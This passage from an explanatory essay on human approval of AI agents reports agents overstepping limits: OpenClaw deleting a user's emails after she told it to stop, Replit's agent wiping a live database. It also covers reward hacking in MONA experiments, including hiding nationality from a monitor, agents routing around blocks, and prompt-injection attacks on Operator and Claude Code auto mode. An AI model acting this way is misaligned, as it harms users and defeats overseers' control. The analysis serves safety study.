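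MONA wouldn't help if the assistant left the ticket out of the proposal, since that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for the current action. MONA also works only during training and doesn't add an approval gate to the finished agent.

### Three tests of reward hacking

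Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which an agent could cheat over several steps. In each, they compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning and gave both the same rewards. The only difference was whether later rewards counted toward earlier actions.

In the programming environment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a piece of software and then the software itself. Another language model rewarded the agent for tests that were valid and correct, without considering whether they covered the whole problem. The agent then received a reward for the share of its own tests that its code passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. It received higher rewards than the MONA agent but did worse on a separate set of good tests. The setting was artificial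 because the researchers had told the model to be a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve.

The loan environment tested whether an agent could hide information from a monitor. The agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues created the data so that an applicant's cash flow gave the right answer 70 per cent of the time and nationality always did.

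The ordinary agent scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the applicant's nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The agent had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed her nationality to English and kept her finances the same, it warned that she had very little disposable income. Such changes greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but made no difference to the MONA agent's, which was about as high as possible without using nationality.

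In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid nationality. They think the underlying model already tended not to mention it. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce hidden messages, but not that the monitor caused them.

In Camera Dropbox, a simple grid game, the agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Pushing in one box in 10 steps would earn 0.90, while blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes in 25 steps would earn 1.75. An agent that plans far enough ahead learns to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushes in one box and stops.

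The researchers also used the game to vary the quality of the approval. They calculated perfect approval from an agent that already behaved as intended, then added random errors. With larger errors, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors there was a planning distance at which it performed well without cheating. Starting from a correct solution is a considerable advantage that the overseer of a new task wouldn't have.

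### Approval based on results

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would respond to nationality, and the cheating returned. An overseer who judges a step by what it led to can therefore reward a hack without understanding it.

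The MONA researchers describe a range of possible approvers. The most cautious one asks whether the action would help her finish the task herself. They generally prefer an approver who predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. The approver could also delegate the prediction, for example to a market in which traders bet on the agent's eventual reward. But traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high reward without telling her why. If she waits for the real outcome and rewards that, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

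For Marta's assistant, this would mean collecting her ratings before Friday rather than after. If she rates the plan afterward by how smoothly the day went, she may reward the assistant for something she would have rejected beforehand, such as telling the candidate that Marta was ill. Rating early is still counterintuitive, because she knows more on Saturday about whether the plan was good.

MONA agents also give up some performance. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer probably wouldn't have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on current systems and recommended better monitoring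 instead.

### A follow-up with learned approval

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined a version of the game in which a neural network chooses the moves. In the original team's released data, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of games and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. This confirms that the released data match the original claim, but it doesn't independently replicate the training.

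Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned prediction. Two simple programs estimated how likely each move was to be part of the intended behaviour or the hack, and the difference between their estimates served as the approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

The lack of cheating may mean little, because an agent that can hardly do the task has few chances to cheat. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. Longer training could make the agent competent or bring the cheating back. An approval-directed assistant would always rely on a learned model of its overseer, so the version with learned approval is the closer test of Christiano's proposal. However, this pilot is too small to show whether learned approval can be both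 safe and useful.

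## Browser and inbox agents that decide for themselves when to ask

Christiano's approval-directed agent would decide for itself when to consult its overseer, and some commercial agents do this too. Their developers specify which actions need approval, but the agent has to recognize when it is about to take one. If it doesn't, it acts without asking the user.

### How OpenAI taught Operator to ask

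Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, used a web browser to do chores such as ordering groceries and making reservations. It looked at screenshots and controlled the cursor and keyboard. The *Operator System Card* (2025) says OpenAI sorted tasks and steps by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm. The company wanted Operator to ask the user before steps such as making a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event, and to refuse a few tasks, such as trading stocks.

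OpenAI also ran the model without these safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users. The model made 13 mistakes, eight of which a user could have reversed within a few minutes. The other five were more serious: it sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed email labels in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and ordered the wrong food. Marta would probably notice most of these if the agent showed her the recipient, the date or the order before acting.

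OpenAI has said little about how it trained the model to ask. In May 2025, it replaced the original model with one based on its o3 reasoning model. OpenAI (2025) says it fine-tuned the new model on datasets designed to teach it when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse, but doesn't describe the examples in them.

Soon after Operator's release, the security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained a copy of its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's messages (Willison, 2025). In the published text, *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, OpenAI tells the model to ask before the final step of any task with "external side effects", including purchases, deletions, appointments and messages, and not to ask before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart.

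OpenAI later relied more on the written policy, and by April 2026 it was training its models to follow whatever written confirmation policy they received, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). This lets OpenAI update the policy quickly and lets developers adapt it to their products. A company that uses the model to process routine orders could tell it to ask for confirmation less often.

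### How often the agents ask

OpenAI measures an agent's recall, which is how often it asks for confirmation when it should. In OpenAI's test of 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action, the first Operator had an average recall of 92 per cent and the o3 version scored 94 per cent. ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browsing with research and programming tools, scored 91 per cent, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The most recent recall scores are in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

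| Agent or model | Date | General recall | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (GPT-4o) | January 2025 | 92% | Not given | Not given |
| Operator (o3) | May 2025 | 94% | 100% | Not given |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

General recall has hardly changed in 18 months, although the models became much more capable in other ways. Part of the remaining gap may come from the test. OpenAI considers the figure for ChatGPT agent an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were evaluation errors. When it published that figure, it also gave new scores for the two versions of Operator, 90.8 and 92.1 per cent, both lower than before. A difference of two points between rows therefore means little. OpenAI gives the number of tasks only for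 the original test.

Recall also doesn't count unnecessary questions. An agent that asked before every click would score 100 per cent and be unbearable to use.

OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90 per cent. It doesn't explain the calculation, but the figure is close to the agent's recall, the share of bad actions it asks about, which was 92 per cent. The estimate would follow from that recall if users caught every mistake the agent asked them about. If users caught 60 per cent of those mistakes, confirmations would stop 55 per cent of bad actions (0.92 × 0.60). Perfect recall would raise this to 60 per cent, while users catching 90 per cent would raise it to 83 per cent. On these numbers, OpenAI would gain more by helping users judge requests than by making the agent ask more reliably.

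### Requests that the user never sees

That comparison assumes that the agent is as likely to ask about a bad action as about a good one. It may be less likely to ask about a bad one, because it relies on the same understanding to decide whether to ask as it does to act. Before it clicks a button, the agent has to infer what the button will do, whether the policy covers it, and whether the user has already agreed to it. If the agent thinks a "Continue" button opens another page when the button actually places an order, it will see no reason to ask and will order something by mistake.

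An assistant that wrongly decides it doesn't need to ask has made an error of inference, as it would if it misjudged why Marta wants her Friday clear. Marta has a chance to refuse a bad plan when the assistant proposes it, but if it acts without asking, her ability to catch bad plans doesn't help, and she may learn of the action only from its effects. The error wouldn't appear in a log of her approvals either, because the log would contain only the requests she received.

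Users will also notice unnecessary questions much more readily than missing ones, so a developer that relies on complaints will hear mostly from people who want the agent to ask less. OpenAI warns developers that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September 2026, is more likely to ask when an answer could materially change the result, and may stop when the user expects it to continue. These are mostly requests for information rather than permission, like LookOut's, but users who find them annoying may not care about the difference.

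An attacker can also exploit an agent's control over when to ask. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that an agent reading it will follow them. OpenAI lists confirmations among its defences, but the same model has to both resist the instructions and ask for confirmation. In one test without OpenAI's other defences, such as a separate monitor, ChatGPT agent resisted 67 per cent of attacks that tried to make it fetch sensitive data and send it out through the visual browser. Newer models resist better. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 per cent for Astra on a set of 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan.

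For Astra, OpenAI measured what agents did as well as whether they asked. It put models in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, and counted outcomes the user hadn't wanted. Every task could be done safely. OpenAI ran each model with and without the written confirmation policy.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
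|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four fifths. It made much less difference to Astra, which caused fewer unwanted outcomes without the policy than Sol did with it. With the policy, both models leaked data at least nearly as often as they made unauthorized purchases. Astra's leak rate rose slightly, from 4.3 to 4.5 per cent, which may be chance, since OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks. But a leak can be harder to recognize than a purchase, since sharing a file with the wrong group may be enough to cause one.

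Sol's results also show how much a recall score depends on the test. Sol asked before 98 per cent of financial transactions in the recall test, but here it made unauthorized transactions in 7.4 per cent of the relevant cases, even with the policy in place. The two tests use different tasks and count different things, but a model that reliably asks before an ordinary purchase may be less reliable when it isn't obvious that a purchase is taking place.

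### Choices before the final step

Even an agent that always asks before the final step has usually made many choices by then. If Marta tells a browser agent to book a train, it chooses the departure time, fare and seat, and decides whether to leave a box ticked that adds insurance. It then asks whether to pay £64. She can refuse, but she can't object to the insurance unless she knows about it. Operator's instructions not to ask about intermediate steps save her from constant interruptions but leave most of the choices to the agent.

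Some websites exploit these choices with dark patterns, which are interfaces designed to manipulate people. Examples include boxes ticked in advance, costs that appear only late in a purchase, and questions worded to get the wrong answer. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested six agents on 16 kinds of dark pattern. The agents were Operator, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, and four general-purpose language models connected to a browser. Each agent could abandon a task, because people can also avoid being manipulated by giving up on a frustrating website.

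In one case, an agent running on GPT-4o had to subscribe to a content creator. A misleading question led it to treat consent to personalized advertising as a requirement for subscribing. It ticked the box as it would any other form field, agreeing to share the user's information without asking. The user lost some privacy before any final confirmation could have appeared.

Tang and colleagues recorded whether an agent's stated reasoning mentioned the manipulation and whether its actions avoided it. The agents often failed to notice dark patterns, and even when they did notice, they tended to put finishing the task first. A confirmation policy would therefore have to make an agent stop for a suspicious box as well as notice it.

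They then compared the best-performing agent with people doing similar tasks alone and people supervising the agent. The supervisors could watch, interrupt and take over, much as in Operator's watch mode. Supervision helped the agent avoid more dark patterns, but the agent and supervisor together still weren't reliable. People working alone fell for dark patterns through habit and mental shortcuts. Supervisors had more to keep track of and sometimes focused so narrowly that they missed other parts of the page.

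On sensitive websites such as email services, OpenAI's Operator runs in watch mode, which pauses it if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. The pause doesn't depend on the model deciding to ask, so it avoids the problem of missed confirmations. But watch mode can check only that someone is there. A user could keep the page open and move the mouse now and then without reading any of it.

An action that looks like an intermediate step can also have an immediate effect. Willison describes an attack in which Operator opened the user's logged-in Hacker News account, copied the private email address and leaked it through a text box. If a page transmits text as it is typed, an agent that asks for approval only before clicking "Submit" will already have sent the text.

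### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Director of Alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, although she had told it to ask first. It ran on her Mac mini, and she could message it from her phone. Yue had spent weeks trying it on a test inbox, where it worked well, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

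She then gave it her real inbox, with a simple propose-then-confirm instruction. In the post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to."

Instead, it began moving emails to the trash. Notes in its commands described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she repeated this in capital letters, but it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed its processes. The agent later acknowledged violating her instructions and apologized, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*.

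Yue blamed compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it shortens long conversations, usually by replacing earlier messages with a summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she wrote that it made the agent lose her original instruction.

Her account is plausible because it explains why the agent behaved well for weeks on a small inbox and failed on a large one. The agent also still had a list of emails to keep, as one would expect if the summary preserved the job but dropped the condition attached to it. But the press reports are based on her posts, so they don't independently confirm her explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* repeats her instruction and the number of deletions. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted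 by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes the agent as ignoring her commands, which is a different fault from losing them. A copy of the text the model received after compaction would show whether her instruction was still there.

Compaction also doesn't easily explain why the agent kept going for three minutes after Yue noticed. Her orders to stop were new messages, so the earlier summary couldn't have removed them. The software may have held them back until the agent finished a series of commands, or the model may have read them and carried on. Killing the processes worked because it didn't require the model to read or obey a message.

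The weeks of testing gave Yue a reason to trust the agent, but the test inbox was too small to trigger the compaction she blamed. Maes had hoped users would come to trust an assistant by watching it learn. That works only if the assistant works under the same conditions during the trial as it will later.

A similar accident had already happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, an investor building an application with the coding company Replit's agent, reported that it had deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. He had told it not to make changes without his permission. Compaction isn't needed to explain Lemkin's case, but in both cases the agent could delete the data and was restricted only by a written instruction. Replit's chief executive responded by announcing that the company would automatically separate development databases from live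 ones.

### Gates that ordinary software enforces

Replit's remedy limits the agent's access instead of relying on instructions in the conversation. An agent without access to the live database can't delete it, even if it has forgotten or misunderstood its instructions. Developers can also let the agent keep its access but require human approval before the agent uses it. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes several ways to do this.

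In one of them, the agent's model writes code that calls connectors, which are functions for using other services such as email. The developer marks certain calls as requiring approval. When the code reaches a marked call, the software waits for someone to approve or reject it, whether or not the model would have asked for approval. Amazon Web Services has a similar setting in Bedrock, its service for building agents, where a developer can require the user's confirmation before the agent calls a particular function.

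Another of Cloudflare's designs pauses a whole task until someone approves it. In its example, a program checks that an expense claim is for more than zero, reports the amount awaiting approval, and waits up to seven days. If an approver agrees, the program processes the claim. If nobody answers in time, it stops with an error without processing the claim. Ordinary code fills in the amount from the claim, so the language model can't describe it more attractively. The developer can also have the program send a reminder after four hours and notify a manager after 24. A pause can last months without keeping the agent running, but a longer wait leaves more time for the situation to change before approval arrives.

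If Yue's agent could only have deleted emails through a gated function, it would have stopped at the first deletion. Compaction would not have mattered, because the rule would have been in the software, not in the text it compressed. A rule in the system prompt is less likely to be lost to compaction than one typed in a chat, because software usually resends the system prompt with each request, but the model still has to follow it.

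An enforced gate fails if the agent can go around it. OpenClaw was running commands in a terminal, which usually offers several ways to do the same thing. A gate on one email program wouldn't stop an agent that could reach the same account through another. The agent also must not be able to change the gate's settings or click its approve button, just as a bank employee who enters a transaction shouldn't have the password of the employee who approves it.

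OpenAI has tested whether its models try to get around a block. In its coding agent Codex, a second model can review commands that would run outside the agent's sandbox and block the ones it considers unsafe. After a block, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3 per cent of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. Astra made no such attempts.

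Both models complied less often with restrictions in the workplace software itself, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64 per cent of runs, and Astra in 19 per cent. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that might have stopped the workarounds. Even so, an agent may look for a way around a restriction, so developers have to find the workarounds before it does.

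### Which actions to put on the list

Someone still has to decide which actions require approval. Cloudflare suggests payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and changes to access rights, and OpenAI's list is similar. These lists are sensible starting points, but the worst mistakes may involve actions that nobody thought to include. The agent that consented to advertising, for example, didn't pay, delete or send anything in the usual sense.

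A developer can go through a connector's functions one by one, because a function called "delete email" nearly always deletes an email. A browser agent has far fewer functions, such as clicking and typing, and each can do almost anything, depending on what is on the screen. Software that asked before every click would stop Marta's agent dozens of times while it booked one train. To ask only before the click that pays, the software would have to identify that click. It could look for words such as "Buy now", but websites use many wordings, and a site using a dark pattern may label the payment button "Continue".

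So enforcement in a browser still requires inference, but the website or another program does it instead of the agent, and may also get it wrong. A separate program at least won't lose Marta's instructions when the agent's conversation gets long. Having the shop or bank hold the purchase until she approves it on her phone is more reliable, because the shop or bank knows what it is about to charge her for.

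The developer also has to decide how much each approval covers. If Yue's agent had needed approval for every deletion, she would have had hundreds of requests to answer, whereas with approval for each command, one yes could have covered everything older than 15 February. A single request that gave the number of emails, listed the senders and let her exclude some would have been better. The software can get these details from the mailbox, but a designer has to know that she needs to see them.

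A developer can combine an enforced gate with the model's judgment by putting a fixed gate in front of the few functions that could do serious damage and leaving the model to decide when to ask about everything else. If the model misses 7 per cent of the remaining cases, as Sol did in OpenAI's general test, the misses will at least be among actions the developer considered less dangerous. Marta's assistant could then never email a job candidate without her approval, but it would have to work out for itself that she would also want to know before it declined a meeting with her director.

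## Claude Code's move from permission prompts to auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for the user's approval before nearly every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system, which can do anything from listing files to erasing a disk). The software around the model enforced this, so the model couldn't skip this step. But users approved almost everything, and many found ways to stop the questions. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews commands in the user's place, and in August it began making auto mode the default.

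### How users escaped the prompts

Anthropic's March announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, acknowledged that users could not give Claude Code a large task and walk away, because it would keep stopping for approval. Users could easily get around this by writing allow-rules, which let certain commands run without approval, or by turning off the prompts altogether with a setting called "dangerously skip permissions". A sandbox was safer, but users had to configure it for each new capability, and it interfered with work that needed the network.

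By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the terminal version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can run other commands. About 62 per cent had either used the bypass setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. An allow-rule is a kind of action envelope, but someone who wants to save a few clicks and allows all Python programs has probably approved far more than they realize.

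Users approved 97 per cent of the permission prompts they received. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93 per cent. Neither figure measures how often users catch actions they should reject. Users can say no, though, since they reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

Some of that difference must come from what a rejection means. Someone who rejects a plan can tell Claude what to change, so ordinary feedback probably counts as rejection. Plans are also easier to judge, because users know what they want but have to work out what a command will do. The people who approved the Revlon payment failed to work out what it would do.

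### What the second model checks

In auto mode, Claude Code puts each action through a fixed sequence of checks. It first applies the user's rules, though auto mode suspends allow-rules broad enough to permit almost anything, such as the one for Python programs. It then allows most actions that only read files, and most edits to files in the project folder, which the user can review later with version control. It sends nearly everything else to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

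The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it processes the same information again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

The classifier judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it. It receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and Claude's earlier commands. The software removes Claude's explanations and the contents of any files and web pages Claude has read. Anthropic did this so that Claude's explanations couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision and hostile text on a web page couldn't reach it.

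When the engineers left Claude's explanations and the file contents in, the classifier did worse on real cases of Claude overstepping. When they also took out the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Because the classifier doesn't see Claude's explanations or the file contents, its review is close to the independent check that the nurses in Sydney almost never carried out, but it can't verify some facts. If Claude tries to cancel a job by its number, for example, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked the number up or made it up.

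Under the authorization rules, anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. If Marta's assistant worked this way, the classifier would receive the words "clear my Friday" and a command to send a message to a job candidate. It should block the message, however good the assistant's reasons were, because Marta never mentioned writing to anyone.

At launch, the classifier had more than 20 default rules for what to block, and Anthropic now lists dozens. They cover, among other things:

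- permanently destroying files that existed before the session
- sending sensitive data to outside services
- releasing software to a live service
- granting access rights
- merging code that no human has approved
- changing the agent's own permissions or oversight

The user can clear many of these blocks by telling Claude that the action is allowed, but the message has to name the action and what makes it dangerous. Permission to overwrite a branch's history, for example, must say which branch. Each permission covers only one action unless the user says it is a standing permission. This is a form of binding, except that a model decides whether the action matches the approval. The classifier is supposed to block some actions, such as sending secrets outside, whatever the user says in the chat. To do these things, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

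Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push" (meaning don't upload code to the shared repository), the classifier should block every push until the user lifts the restriction. But it rereads the restriction from the conversation each time, so compaction can remove it. Summer Yue blamed the same fault for her deleted emails. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write a deny-rule, which the software stores separately from the conversation.

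### When control returns to the user

When auto mode blocks an action, it normally sends the reason to Claude instead of prompting the user. Claude is supposed to find a safer way to do the task without trying to get around the restriction. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary prompts return. If the user then approves the action, auto mode resumes.

Some prompts remain even in auto mode. Users can write ask-rules for commands they always want to be asked about. If Claude tries to delete something like the user's whole home folder, the terminal version asks for approval and refuses the deletion if nobody responds within two minutes. This is still level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the software acts only if the user approves, but the deadline lets the agent get on with other work. The software also refuses an action if the classifier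 fails to return a verdict.

The agent's ability to look for another route is useful when the classifier blocks something harmless, but it makes refusals harder to interpret. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from Codex. Codex stopped asking and carried on working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. A user who tells an agent not to read a password file, for example, hasn't ruled out other ways of getting the password. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach.

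Auto mode became the default for Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, while Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. By November it was the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Manual prompts are still the default for organizations using Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law and for automated runs with nobody present. In automated runs, the software denies anything that needs approval unless the developer has arranged another way to grant it. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on individual and team plans the following week, which meant the classifier's judgment about authorization would affect many people who don't write software.

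### The test with 1,053 people

To justify the change, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about what they approved. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving the command did no harm.

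The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6 per cent of the time. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic gives enough figures to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a human check after the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0 per cent to only 89.6 per cent. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, or about 5 per cent, whereas the classifier would have caught 88 per cent of the commands that the testers missed.

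The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17 per cent early on but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate didn't change. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even early in a session about five in six testers approved the dangerous command.

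In the example of Marta's interview, asking broke even at a catch rate of 20 per cent. Even fresh testers caught less than that, while the classifier caught far more. The threshold is only illustrative because the example's gains and losses are made up. If the loss from a bad action were ten times as large, a catch rate of 2 per cent would be enough, and asking even the tired testers would be better than having no check. But asking them would be hard to justify, however large the loss, if the alternative were a classifier that catches far more, takes none of the user's time and rarely blocks safe commands.

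### Doubts about the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers can use it with fewer interruptions. It reports that auto mode users at its team and enterprise customers submit about 25 per cent more code changes. Anthropic's test of the classifier may still be fair, but nobody outside the company has repeated it, and the choice of dangerous commands could have favoured the classifier.

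The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and some may have assumed that nothing they approved could do any damage. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully, so 13.6 per cent may understate the catch rate in real work, but the real rate would have to be far higher to match 89 per cent. Developers at work also have deadlines, which could lower their catch rate.

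A high catch rate is easy to achieve by blocking nearly everything, so the comparison also needs the share of safe commands that the classifier blocks. The August article doesn't give one. The earlier engineering post does, along with the results of each stage:

| Test by Anthropic's engineers | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
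| Overstepping missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data outside missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, the classifier can't be reaching 89 per cent by blocking everything. However, the figures come from Anthropic's own staff, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, which may have changed how often it blocks safe commands.

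When dangerous commands are rare, even a classifier with a low false-alarm rate can block mostly safe ones. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 commands, a classifier that catches 89 per cent of the dangerous ones and blocks 0.4 per cent of the safe ones would stop 89 dangerous commands and about 400 safe ones. If every block led to a prompt, more than four in five prompts would be about safe commands, and users could easily go back to approving them all. Sending blocked commands back to Claude avoids this, as long as Claude finds a safer way to proceed.

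The 17 per cent miss rate is probably a better guide to ordinary use than the 11 per cent in the August study, because it comes from real attempts by Claude to do more than the user had authorized. But with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

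The classifier therefore most needs outside testing on ambiguous requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a stress test of auto mode from deliberately ambiguous authorizations. Yan (2026) notes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that automated permission systems missed some overreach in a test of this kind.

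### Real sessions and attacks

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such analysis, on how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

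This evidence is useful because it comes from people's own projects, but it doesn't show how often harm occurs in each mode. For example, if monitoring flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, these percentages would mean slightly more harm per session in auto mode. Users also chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The result fits the controlled study but would be weak evidence alone.

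Anthropic commissioned two outside tests of how auto mode handles deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that the classifier missed, and Anthropic used them to improve it. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent across all the attacks, some of which Anthropic hadn't seen. In the other test, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. With the checks turned off, an average of only 0.09 per cent succeeded, so the test is much stronger evidence about the models than about auto mode. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with OpenAI's own automated reviewer, was hijacked in 5.83 per cent of attempts. OpenAI had released a newer version of that reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

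Willison wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. On 26 August, less than two weeks after auto mode became the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published attacks that did work on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) reports that they succeeded in three of five, three of five and four of five runs. Rehberger warned that such small samples don't give a general success rate. Still, they show that zero successes in a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that auto mode would stop an attack designed specifically for it.

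### How people handle prompts outside Anthropic's study

Salerno and colleagues found similar habits among people who use coding agents at work, after interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them, and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the share who read requests carefully is probably lower. But 76.6 per cent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and Anthropic's testers may have had less reason to do so.

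Salerno and colleagues warn that an agent shouldn't treat repeated approval as a preference, because it can reflect fatigue or a deadline. Kozierok and Maes's meeting assistant made that mistake. A coding agent that widened its permissions after a user clicked "allow" enough times would make the same mistake with more dangerous actions.

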